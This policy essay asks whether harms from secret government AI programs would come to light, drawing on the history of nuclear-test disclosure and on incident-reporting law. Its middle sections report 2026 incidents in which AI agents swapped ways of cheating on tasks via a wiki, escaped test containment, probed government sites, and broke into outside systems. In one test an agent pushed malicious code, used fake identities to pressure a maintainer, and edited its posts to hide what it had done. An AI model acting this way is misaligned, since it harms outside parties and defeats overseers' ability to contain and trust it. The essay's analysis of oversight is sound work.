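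A royal commission under James McClelland, a former judge and government minister, investigated the British nuclear tests in Australia in 1984 and 1985. It could summon witnesses, and it held hearings in London and Australia. The commission found that the 1953 test took place in winds that an earlier study had shown would produce unacceptable fallout, and that planners had not considered people living downwind. It concluded that the black mist was real but that there was too little evidence to say whether it had blinded Yami Lester, who was a boy at the time. It also found that officials responsible for Aboriginal people's safety during later tests had shown ignorance, incompetence and cynicism. Britain eventually contributed £20 million to cleaning up the site.

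Australia was unusual because it controlled the land and its interests differed from Britain's. It could send its own scientists to the site without requesting British files. Its commission still needed British records to show what officials had known, but those were much harder to get.

### British veterans and their missing blood tests

An estimated 22,000 British servicemen witnessed nuclear tests in Australia and the Pacific between 1952 and 1967. Many believe that the radiation caused their illnesses, and sometimes their children's, and that the results of blood and urine tests taken at the time could help prove it.

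In 2018 a British defense minister, Tobias Ellwood, told Parliament that the Ministry of Defence could not find any information about blood testing. *Ministry of Defence withheld information about nuclear test veterans' records, ex-minister claims* (Wilson, 2026) reports that he now believes some of what he told Parliament, based on the ministry's briefings, was "a complete lie". The ministry replied that it had searched extensively for records and published the findings in full.

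Most of the progress has come from reporters, campaigners and information requests. In 2023 the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's warheads, answered two requests with the titles of 151 records that mentioned blood or urine. A minister published the records the next year, according to a statement on the UK Parliament website. They came from a database of more than 28,000 records on nuclear tests. By April 2026 the government had opened over 19,300 of these to the public at the National Archives, according to a minister's written answer (Sandher-Jones, 2026, *Veterans*). That February, a further request produced a restricted 2014 report on fallout contamination, according to the question put to Coaker (2026, *Veterans*).

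Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own two-year review in July 2026. *Ministry of Defence (MoD) finally admits 'extensive' human radiation experiments* (Boniface, 2026) presented it as an admission that Britain had experimented on its troops. The Royal Air Force's part of the review, Air Historical Branch's *The Nuclear Test Veteran Record Discovery Exercise*, instead describes haphazard blood testing. The air force had no standard policy on blood counts for many of the men at the nuclear tests. It did not take counts from most of the men at the big 1958 explosions because officials did not think they were at risk. Senior air force doctors also considered the counts "scientifically worthless" under service conditions. Until 1958, air force orders did not require doctors to copy results into a man's medical file.

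So some of the missing records probably never existed. But according to the documents, the tests also had a purpose that had little to do with the men's health. Doctors wanted to screen out men who were already ill and be able to show they had done so "in any case in which a claim for damage is made". Similarly, American officials classified the plutonium papers for fear of lawsuits.

The review was too limited to settle the matter. Three air force historians did their part of it alongside their normal work and got permission to open medical files only two months before they had to finish. Boniface (2026) reported in *Nuclear test veterans’ medical records were gathered by secret government lab* that up to 50,000 paper files gathered by scientists at Porton Down, a secret government laboratory, were still unexamined in August. The campaign group LABRATS (2026) pointed out that 92 percent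 of the Navy files in the review's sample lacked required blood tests. It blamed either negligence or a deliberate cover-up, but the figure alone cannot show which.

On November 24, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced an independent panel to oversee the release of documents. Its chair will be James Jones, the bishop who led a similar panel on the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, in which 97 soccer fans died. In *PM statement on Nuclear Test Veterans*, Burnham (2026) promised to settle the panel's membership by the end of the year and its terms by January. He also told Parliament it was a fact that the veterans had suffered illness at rates far above normal. Government-funded studies have generally found little overall difference between the veterans and other servicemen, apart from signs of extra leukemia. The veterans distrust those studies, and Boniface reports that researchers left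 out more than 5,000 veterans.

The panel has no statutory powers. A bill before Parliament would impose a duty of candor on officials dealing with the panel, and Burnham expects them to act as if the bill had already passed, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Nuclear test veterans and their families have waited too long* (2026). The panel aims to publish interim findings by October 2027, 75 years after the first test. Most of the veterans have already died, and Britain still has no dedicated compensation program for the survivors, according to ABC News' *UK nuclear test veterans win 40-year battle for inquiry* (2026).

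### French doses, measured twice

France carried out 193 nuclear tests in Polynesia between 1966 and 1996. Its parliament passed a compensation law in January 2010 that, like the American one, presumed a link between the tests and a list of illnesses. But officials could reject a claim if they judged the risk from the tests negligible, and at first they rejected nearly all claims. Parliament removed that exception in 2017. The next year it let officials reject claims from people who had received less than one millisievert of radiation in a year, the usual limit for the public.

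The outcome therefore depended on who calculated the doses. The main estimates came from France's Atomic Energy Commission, which had developed the bombs. In 2013, after years of litigation by veterans' groups, the government declassified a large set of documents on the tests. The investigative outlet Disclose and Sébastien Philippe, a researcher at Princeton University, used about 2,000 pages of them, along with weather data, to recalculate the doses, and published their results in March 2021.

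The Moruroa Files, a 2021 investigation of French nuclear tests in Polynesia published by the newsroom Disclose, concluded that official figures had understated the highest radiation exposures by a factor of two to ten. The cloud from a July 1974 test drifted over Tahiti, and the investigation estimated that about 110,000 people, close to the whole population of French Polynesia, could have received a dose above the compensation threshold. Disclose counted only 63 Polynesian civilians who had received compensation by 2021.

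The reanalysis used the French military's own old measurements. Secrecy had prevented anyone else from checking the arithmetic for almost 40 years. According to LABRATS, a French parliamentary inquiry recommended in 2025 that France formally apologize to French Polynesia. The inquiry also recommended abandoning the dose threshold.

### The Marshall Islands: an award without the money

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. The largest, on March 1, 1954, dropped radioactive ash on the people of Rongelap Atoll. Ten days later, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that some islanders had been exposed to radiation but had no burns and were well.

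The commission had not counted on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat that had been under the cloud. It reached its home port on March 14 with 23 sick crewmen and a coating of ash, and the Japanese press had the story within days. Japanese scientists found a form of uranium in the ash that helped outsiders work out how the bomb was built. Doctors learned from the same ash what the crew had been exposed to, so officials had good reason to worry that such information could also reveal weapons secrets.

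Compensation took much longer. In 1986 the Marshall Islands became a sovereign state under an agreement with the United States that included a $150 million fund and ended the islanders' lawsuits in American courts. The agreement set aside only $45.75 million of the fund to pay awards made by a Nuclear Claims Tribunal. The tribunal eventually awarded about $2.3 billion for damage to land alone, roughly 50 times that amount. Bikini and Enewetak, the two atolls where the explosions took place, received less than 1 percent of their land awards before the money ran out.

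The Marshall Islanders settled before they could see the evidence. In the 1990s, the US government declassified documents showing that fallout had reached more of the islands than the settlement assumed. The agreement allowed the Marshall Islands to ask Congress for more compensation if important new information emerged. The country did so in 2000, but the Bush administration advised Congress that the request did not qualify, and in 2010 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the islanders' appeals. A settlement reached while one side keeps its files secret is likely to be too small and can be almost impossible to reopen.

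### Secret AI work in closed states

The Soviet cases offer some hope that a serious AI accident in a closed state would eventually become known, because thousands of people would have to work on the program and some of them would leave. Medvedev knew about the contaminated land because he had trained with the people who studied it. Governments also understand that people who leave can reveal secrets. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. Another clue might be that researchers stop publishing, as the missing names were for Medvedev, but companies now keep so much of their AI research private that this would be harder to interpret.

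Harm from AI would leave less physical evidence than the anthrax did. The anthrax killed people along the path of the wind, and confiscating hospital files could not change where they had worked. An AI agent that escaped and damaged computers abroad would leave traces on machines its government did not control. But if a faulty surveillance model led police at home to detain the wrong people, the evidence would be in police files, and each family would know only about its own case.

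Foreign intelligence services might well be the first to learn of a harm, but Mayak is a warning against relying on them to disclose it. If the NSA learned that a Chinese military model had evaded its operators' controls, publishing this could reveal how the NSA got the information, which is a legitimate reason for caution. It could also prompt Americans to ask whether models on the Pentagon's own networks have the same weakness, and the 1978 memo shows how the prospect of such questions can discourage disclosure. Yet the warning would be most useful if the Pentagon's models did have that weakness. Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance to tell each other about faults their systems may share, as many did after Chernobyl for nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders.

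A change of government helps disclosure only if records survive. The KGB took Sverdlovsk's hospital records but kept a list of the dead, which helped scientists trace the leak 13 years later. An AI program could overwrite its logs and delete the faulty version of a model in an afternoon, which might leave a reforming president with no records to release.

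## Would outsiders notice harm from a secret AI program?

Meselson's team could trace the Sverdlovsk anthrax to its source because the wind had carried the spores in a nearly straight line over a city. Nuclear programs also left physical traces, some of which reached people the government had never meant to tell. An AI program would leave most of its traces in computer records, so whether outsiders noticed a harm would depend largely on who owned the computers.

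### What fallout left behind

Photographic film was an early, accidental detector of nuclear fallout. Before the Second World War, Kodak had learned that recycled cardboard could contain radioactive material from the radium industry, so it had a mill in Indiana make packaging from carefully chosen raw materials. Spots still appeared on its film soon after the bombing of Hiroshima, according to *Kodak Film Fogged by the Trinity Test (1945)*, a page by ORAU, a university consortium with a museum of radiation history. J. H. Webb, a Kodak employee, traced the spots to the cardboard and then to fallout from the Trinity test, which took place more than a thousand miles from the mill.

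Film fogged again in the early 1950s, and Kodak complained to the Atomic Energy Commission. Imaging Resource's *Not-so-secret atomic tests* (2013) recounts that the commission dismissed the complaint until Kodak threatened to sue. The commission then agreed to give the whole film industry information about upcoming tests, the weather and predicted fallout. Senator Tom Harkin told a hearing in 1998 that Kodak had obtained advance word of the "expected distribution of radioactive material in order to anticipate local contamination". *U.S. Warned Film Plants, Not Public, About Nuclear Fallout* (Wald, 1997) reports that these warnings continued through most of the 1950s, while the government assured the public that the tests did not threaten health.

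The service was not always good. In the spring of 1954, ash from a Pacific test fell on the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon*. That May, Merril Eisenbud, the commission official who had pressed for safer uranium mines, reported that the manufacturers' association was "unhappy" with the information it had received that spring. He conceded in *Cooperation with the Photographic Industry* (1954) that the association had a point, because the commission had given it very little that was useful.

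The commission shared its fallout forecasts with an entire industry but gave residents less warning. The government had evidence of the danger from milk as early as 1953 but took few protective steps, according to a Deseret News report on an article by the researchers Pat Ortmeyer and Arjun Makhijani. With even a rough forecast, a dairy farmer would have known when to feed the herd stored hay. It is hard to argue that forecasts already shared with an industry were too sensitive for the people living under the fallout, although a few companies can keep a secret better than a whole county can.

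Kodak found out because it had physicists, a product that recorded radiation and lawyers who could threaten a suit. Ordinary families had no similar way to detect radiation until later. From 1958, a citizens' group in St. Louis collected baby teeth so that scientists could measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that growing teeth absorb much as they do calcium. The first results, in 1961, showed rising amounts in children born after the tests began.

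But physical traces did not guarantee discovery. Nobody outside the government is known to have spotted the Green Run's iodine before it decayed.

### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

American officials often describe AI in nuclear terms. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the current race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such comparisons are misdirecting policy. A president who orders a nuclear launch kills people directly, whereas when the head of an AI company releases a model, the harm comes later, when other people use it maliciously. She accepts that the comparison is useful in one respect, since both technologies give single individuals enormous responsibility.

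Her point about delayed harm matters for disclosure. The Nevada fallout came from a known place at a known time, so scientists could trace it forward from the explosion or back from the contamination. But when someone causes harm with a tool, investigators look for that person and may never ask where the tool came from.

The point about public release matters less here, because a secret program does not release its model. Most of the harm would come from the government's use of the model, and in that respect the program would closely resemble Hanford. Unlike at Hanford, the contractor may sell a version of the same model to the public. Outsiders could then learn a good deal about the model's general faults, though not about what it had done in secret.

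### Agents that get into other people's computers

Outsiders have the best chance of noticing an AI agent when it enters someone else's systems. Several cases in 2026 tested this, although companies, not governments, were training or evaluating the agents.

In May, agents that OpenAI was testing began posting on DSEwiki, a German site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They used it to exchange ways of cheating on their tasks. In late August two outsiders, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits while searching the open web for signs of unauthorized agent behavior. Nobody had tipped them off (Stan, 2026, *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*). OpenAI had already known for weeks but had not told the public, which it admitted only after the researchers published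 their findings on September 4 (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*).

On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut demanded a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorization. Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. A week later, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing unexpected behavior, along with six reports.

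On September 25, the day after the senator's deadline, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. The company found this in its own review, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). The agents had read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and public Census Bureau data. In one case they went beyond their instructions by posting public SEC material elsewhere on the internet. Neither OpenAI nor the SEC found that the agents had reached anything confidential. OpenAI warned the agencies and, within hours of telling the public, paused training of its latest models, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The events happened in the summer, so the public disclosure probably came weeks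 or a few months later.

Outsiders revealed the most aggressive attempt. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, announced the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website. According to *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers knew because the agents had fetched pages through a Portuguese web archive, which recorded more than 200,000 requests to the site on June 17. The hacking attempt was crude and failed. The researchers told the department on September 25, 100 days after the attempt, and the department replied that it had found no sign of any impact.

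A hundred days is far less than the 36 years that Hanford's neighbors waited, but the researchers relied on clues that a secret program would be unlikely to leave. More than 10,000 of the requests included a tag beginning with "oai", and an intelligence agency would presumably take care not to label its traffic. The agents also seemed to be looking up the answer to a question in a benchmark that Google had published, so anyone could compare the requests with the question. The government's benchmark for covered frontier models is classified, so an outsider who found traces of an agent working on it would not recognize the task.

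Attribution often fails even without such precautions. Cable and colleagues found similar attempts against Library and Archives Canada in May and June, but were not confident that OpenAI's agents had made them. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a running list, includes an October case marked "Model and operator unknown". Nothing suggests that a government was responsible, but an outsider could not rule that out.

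Outsiders also see mainly what happens in public places. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that six sets of investigators had found more than ten other sites the agents had used to communicate, including obscure wikis and online text storage pages. No web archive copies the traffic inside a hospital. The hospital's technicians might find an intruder there, but they would have only their own logs and no reason to compare them with anyone else's.

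People inside a program have far better information, although they can misread it too. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, and that staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. About a month before the alert, an internal team had seen agents getting onto the internet without permission. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that the AI evaluation organization METR assembled largely from companies' own publications, warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

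### A government test that reached real people

The closest real event to the hypothetical hospital case happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, its staff were running a cybersecurity exercise with internet access enabled and the developers' misuse filters turned off. One agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but a human maintainer refused to accept the code.

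AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. On the morning of July 28, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted. The institute published its account on August 4, about ten days after the first of these actions. A follow-up in October, AISI (2026), examined why the model had behaved this way and repeated that no real-world harm had resulted.

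This incident had by far the shortest disclosure delay of any government incident in this history. The speed was partly luck, because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. If the agent had not used Tor, the general security system might have taken longer to detect the incident.

Outsiders could see some of what was happening. The maintainer recognized a problem with the code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it in an isolated environment. But they could see only a few accounts pushing suspicious software, which could also have been the work of an ordinary criminal. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Only the institute could connect those accounts to a government test.

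AISI exists partly to publish what it learns, and the test was not part of a secret program. If a military agency had run the same test on a classified model, the maintainer would presumably still have refused the code. But unless a rule required the agency to disclose the test, or someone inside chose to, the maintainer might never have learned who was behind it.

Contractors can also report problems. On July 29 Irregular, a firm that tests models for OpenAI, told the company that a setup error had given agents access to the public internet during an exercise that was supposed to be sealed off. OpenAI later published an account of the incident. In a classified program, the firm would report to the agency, and the report might not be shared beyond it.

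### A leaked capability

A secret program can also do harm by losing control of what it has built. In April 2026 Anthropic was offering its Mythos model to only around 40 organizations because it considered the model too dangerous for wide release. It then investigated reports that a small group had gained access through an outside vendor, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities*. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of activity beyond that vendor. The public learned of the suspected leak within days of the company's announcement, but it already knew the model existed.

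The best precedent from a secret program involves an ordinary hacking tool. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools it had apparently stolen from the NSA. A month later, attackers used one of them in WannaCry, a worm that locked computers around the world and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Researchers recognized the tool inside the worm because they could compare it with the code the Shadow Brokers had published.

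A stolen model might leave no such trace. The thieves could run it on their own machines and use it to write new code for each attack, and the victims would find only the code. Investigators might suspect that an unusually capable AI system had helped, but several companies now sell such systems and others give theirs away, so this would not point them to a particular laboratory. This is the most serious case of the downstream harm Gibbons describes. Unless the thieves boasted or an insider spoke, the agency that lost the model could be the only party that knew.

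### A wrong target

A mistaken airstrike leaves more physical evidence than any other AI harm considered here. On August 29, 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first said it had stopped an Islamic State bomber. Reporters used security camera footage and interviews to show that the targeted driver was an aid worker who had been loading water containers, and the Pentagon admitted the mistake 19 days after the strike.

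As far as anyone knows, that was a human error, but the evidence on the ground would have been the same if a model had picked out the car. Neighbors and reporters can establish that a strike hit the wrong people, but they cannot tell from the site whether an analyst, an informant or software supplied the target. They might suspect software if several strikes repeated the same odd error, such as mistaking one kind of water truck for a missile launcher. To see the pattern, they would have to visit many sites, often in a war zone. They would then have to rule out that one badly trained team had made all the mistakes.

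The military would hold the records that could show whether an AI model contributed to a harmful strike. Even those records might not help if the officer who approved the strike never noted how much the model's suggestion influenced the decision.

### Wrongful suspicion or detention

Someone whom police detain because of a faulty model knows about the detention but usually not its cause. In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, because her name was on the government's no-fly list. She sued, and the government invoked the state secrets privilege. In 2014, after a trial, a judge made public that she was on the list because an FBI agent had misread a form in 2004 and checked the wrong boxes.

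That was one careless entry by one person, and it took nine years and a lawsuit to expose it. With a model, the same mistake could affect thousands of people at once, which ought to make it easier to detect. But visa officers don't mention the model when they refuse someone, and an applicant who suspects one was used has no more evidence than an applicant refused because an officer disliked them. Lawyers who handle many such cases are probably the outsiders most likely to notice a sudden rise in refusals, especially if it began in the same week in several cities.

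Outsiders who noticed a rise in harm would still be guessing at the cause, because a new policy or supervisor could produce the same rise and the agency could refuse to confirm that it used an AI model.

### A slow bias in official decisions

The hardest harm to see from outside is a small, steady bias across many decisions. Suppose an agency normally refuses 10 percent of applicants for some permit, and a faulty model raises the rate to 12 percent for people from one region. The model would cause one in six of that group's refusals, the same proportion as in the leukemia example, and no single refusal would look unusual. An outsider comparing random samples of the two groups would need about 3,800 decisions from each, more than most lawyers see in a career, to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

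People have uncovered this sort of bias when the system was not secret and the harm was much larger. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used software to pick out childcare benefit claims for closer checks, and the software treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. The parents had letters with the tax authority's name on them, so lawyers, reporters and members of parliament were able to piece the scandal together over several years. It brought down the government in January 2021.

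Scientists found radioactive strontium in children's teeth without the Atomic Energy Commission's help because parents had the teeth. When an agency uses a classified model to make decisions, the agency holds the records of those decisions. Calculating the model's error rate requires records of the applicants it treated correctly as well as those it treated wrongly, so only the agency or someone with access to its files could do it.

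## Would today's rules make a secret AI program report an incident?

A hospital's technicians could find an intruder in their computers and never learn that a government agent was responsible, so they would depend on someone inside the program having a duty to report it. In November 1994, staff of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments examined a similar problem in *An Analysis of the Green Run*, a draft memo for the committee's members. They considered whether the environmental laws of 1994, had they existed in 1949, would have stopped the Green Run or made it public. For each law, they worked out what it would have required, who would have reviewed the plan and what the public would have heard. The same method works for a secret AI program.

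### The Green Run under the laws of 1994

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects in advance, and normally to publish the study and invite comment. Had the law been in force at the time of the Green Run, the Air Force would have had to consider alternatives, but because the experiment was classified, it could have kept its analysis secret and held no public hearings.

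The Clean Air Act might have caused the Air Force more trouble. The staff estimated that the most exposed person received the equivalent of about 6 millirem to the whole body, nearly all at once. The 1994 limit was 10 millirem for a whole year. Hanford would have had to report the release to the EPA, which would probably have been concerned. However, the president could have set the limit aside in the "paramount national interest", and the staff thought he might easily have done so in 1949, shortly after the first Soviet atomic test. He would not have had to tell Congress until the end of the year.

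The staff also doubted that any reviewer could have done much, because even an EPA official with a clearance would have been in no position to dispute the military's claim that national security required the release.

By 1994 the EPA ran a network of radiation monitors that did not depend on the military's cooperation, and it made the readings public. The staff were certain this network would have detected the Green Run's iodine. They also thought the Green Run would probably have been unnecessary if such a network had existed at the time, because the Air Force was trying to learn how to detect this kind of release. There is no comparable public network for detecting stray AI agents.

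In its final report, ACHRE gave "a qualified yes" to the question of whether another Green Run could happen, though it thought nobody would want to repeat that particular experiment.

### Secret reviews in practice

In March 1996 the GAO, Congress's auditor, told a Senate committee that the EPA had two people with high-level clearances who reviewed classified impact statements, the full environmental studies (Steinhardt 1996, *Environmental Oversight of Classified Federal Research*). They saw perhaps two or three a year. The CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had not been sending the EPA any statements, classified or not. The EPA staff assigned to the CIA and the NSA did not know whom to contact there, and the EPA had no complete list of the classified sites subject to environmental law.

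Agencies could also avoid outside review by writing a shorter study, called an environmental assessment. The Energy Department did this in 1994 for Project Sapphire, which secretly moved highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan to Oak Ridge. The EPA did not have to review the assessment, and the department told the public about it once the uranium had arrived. The secrecy seems reasonable, since advance notice might have helped a thief and the department ended it once that danger had passed.

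Courts can do little about secret reviews, mainly because of the U.S. Supreme Court's 1981 decision in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*. The Navy had built ammunition stores in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons, and its rules forbade it to confirm or deny that any were there. It wrote no environmental impact statement because it had concluded that the buildings would not significantly affect the environment. Opponents sued, and the Ninth Circuit ordered the Navy to publish a "hypothetical" statement on the effects of operating a site that could store nuclear weapons.

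The Supreme Court reversed that order without dissent. Congress had tied publication of impact statements to the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts classified material. The Court reasoned that if the Navy could withhold a real statement, it could not be required to write a hypothetical one for the public. The Navy also needed a statement only if it proposed to store nuclear weapons there, and nobody could establish in court whether it had proposed to. The next year, a federal court in California applied the ruling to another naval weapons store. It held that whether the Navy needed a statement was "beyond judicial scrutiny", according to ELR's *Laine v. Weinberger* (1982).

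Under the 1981 ruling, an agency with a secret project must still consider its environmental effects in private, but people living nearby cannot find out whether it did. The details changed in 2025, when the White House withdrew the government-wide NEPA regulations and left agencies to follow their own procedures.

### An agent in a hospital's computers

NEPA covers the physical environment, so it would not help people harmed by a computer intrusion, but other rules might. The following hypothetical case adds detail to the earlier hospital example.

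Suppose an American company trains a frontier model, and the Defense Department adapts it into a classified hacking agent. During a test, somebody leaves a supposedly sealed network connected to the internet. The agent gets out and disrupts the computers of a regional hospital in California. The staff work from paper for two days, and a patient dies after a monitor fails.

Much of this has already happened, though without the secrecy or the death. According to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Gone Rogue*, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs in July 2026 and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. The models had been told they were in a closed simulation, but a setup error had given them live internet access. They got in by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, that would probably work on many hospitals too.

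### State laws and the company's duty

California was the first state with a reporting law for frontier models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to whoever trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. If the Defense Department had trained the model itself, the law would almost certainly not apply, because a state generally cannot regulate a federal agency without Congress's consent. In the hospital case a company trained the model, so the company may have a duty to report.

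The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Of the kinds of incident the law lists, the best fit is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". If the patient had survived unharmed, the company would probably have had nothing to report, even though the agent had shut down a hospital's computers. Most kinds of incident on the list would not fit. One is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event, and the harm at the hospital was far smaller. Another is a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, but here the military was running the agent.

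The law also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", but the scope of this exclusion is arguable. It is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, a term the clause on loss of control does not use, so on a literal reading the patient's death would still count. The company could reply that the legislature plainly meant to leave federal programs alone. California could answer that the break-in at the hospital was unlawful even if the test was lawful. No court seems to have decided the point.

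A second and probably more important exception is that SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A classified contract would almost certainly forbid the company from telling uncleared state officials what happened. The company may also not know about the incident, because the agent was running on the military's network, and the 15 days to report begin only when the company discovers the incident.

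Even if the company did report, the public would learn very little. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and no provision requires anyone to tell the hospital. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary for the legislature and governor, but it must anonymize the information and leave out anything that would compromise national security.

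The part of SB 53 most likely to help the hospital is a separate duty for emergencies. A developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. If the agent were still in the hospital's systems, the police could pass on the warning. The hospital may also file a report, but it would have to explain why the event qualified, and it would not know that a frontier model was involved.

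New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, which aligned some key definitions with California's, in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The main difference is that New York requires faster reporting. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours begin once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a company could not delay reporting by prolonging its investigation.

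New York also exempts the reports from its public records law. Its definition of catastrophic risk, as published by the New York State Senate, excludes lawful federal activity, as California's does, so a hospital in New York would not be much better off than one in California.

California and New York can both let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. If California did this, its officials might receive no reports, because the federal rule would not have to require reports to the state. New York would still require copies, but a company could not lawfully send a classified report to state officials who lack clearances, so this requirement would probably not work for secret programs.

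### The European dispute over testing

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code that many large developers have signed sets deadlines of two days for such a disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

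Even if the hospital were in Belgium and the company sold its model in Europe, the EU AI Act would not cover the classified agent, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever runs them. The company's position is less clear, because the exclusion refers to AI systems, while the duty to report serious incidents applies to the general-purpose model underneath. The company sells that model to ordinary customers, so it is hard to call it exclusively military. The company would presumably say that the excluded system caused the incident. As far as anyone knows, no court has tested either reading.

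A second argument would apply even to a civilian program. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, interprets this exemption as including experiments, the initial training run and later training that improves the model. On that reading, the Act never covered an agent that escaped while still in testing.

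The Act does regulate one exception, testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes such testing as temporary trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. An accidental escape doesn't fit well as either laboratory research or real-world testing, because the testers planned a laboratory exercise but the hospital was real and nobody there had agreed to take part.

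The dispute became practical after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In September MLex (2026) reported that the Commission was assessing those incidents, while lawmakers and legal experts asked whether the Act needed updating to cover models still in testing. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

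Treating an escape as real-world testing would serve the law's purpose better, since the exemption makes most sense when a test can't harm anyone outside it. But a court might hesitate to stretch a term that describes planned and approved trials. The Commission has a stronger argument if the company was already selling the same model in Europe, because the exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market. The company could respond that the adapted version was a new model.

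### Federal rules for secret AI

The US government has long treated its national security systems separately from its other AI. According to a 2024 essay in Just Security, President Biden's 2023 order on AI set up two tracks. Ordinary agencies had to follow White House guidance that included risk assessments, independent testing and some transparency, while national security systems were to have their own rules. The essay's objection was that the definition of a national security system was so broad that it might cover immigration enforcement as well as military targeting. In 2025 the Trump administration replaced the guidance for ordinary agencies but kept the exemption for national security systems.

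Biden issued the separate rules in October 2024, as a memorandum with an accompanying framework. The framework banned some uses of AI and required extra precautions for others it labeled high-impact. One of these was deploying AI malware that could rewrite its own code and spread by itself or disrupt critical infrastructure. That comes close to the hospital case, although the military could say it was only testing its agent, not deploying it. The framework also directed agencies to set up ways to report and investigate misuse. But those reports would stay inside the government, and the framework gave injured outsiders no right to hear about them.

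It is doubtful whether the framework still binds anyone. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but that did not automatically cancel the memorandum. In June 2026 he issued a new memorandum on adopting advanced models quickly, which now directs the same agencies. Executive Order 14409 adds no duty to report incidents.

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was last updated in January 2023. It requires senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before use, and commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It would not apply here because it explicitly excludes autonomous cyber tools. Even for an armed drone, it is mostly about preventing accidents and does not require anyone to tell the victims if one happens.

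The defense secretary must notify the congressional armed services and defense spending committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. The law defines this, in part, as an operation intended to have effects outside places where American forces are already fighting. It excludes covert action and training exercises to which every affected country has consented. Nobody intended the agent to reach the hospital, so the Pentagon could argue that its escape was an accident rather than an operation, and the rule may not cover it.

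The answer would be different if an intelligence agency such as the NSA had run the test as part of its intelligence work. The National Security Act requires intelligence agencies to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures. An agent that escaped and killed a patient ought to qualify, but the law sets no deadline in hours, and the agency initially decides what is significant.

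### What would reach the patients

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, is the only rule that clearly requires anyone to write to patients. A hospital must notify patients within 60 days of discovering a breach of their unsecured medical records. If the agent had opened or locked those records, the patients would probably get a letter from the hospital describing an intrusion by an unknown party.

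The table applies each rule to the case as described, with the hospital in California unless the row indicates otherwise.

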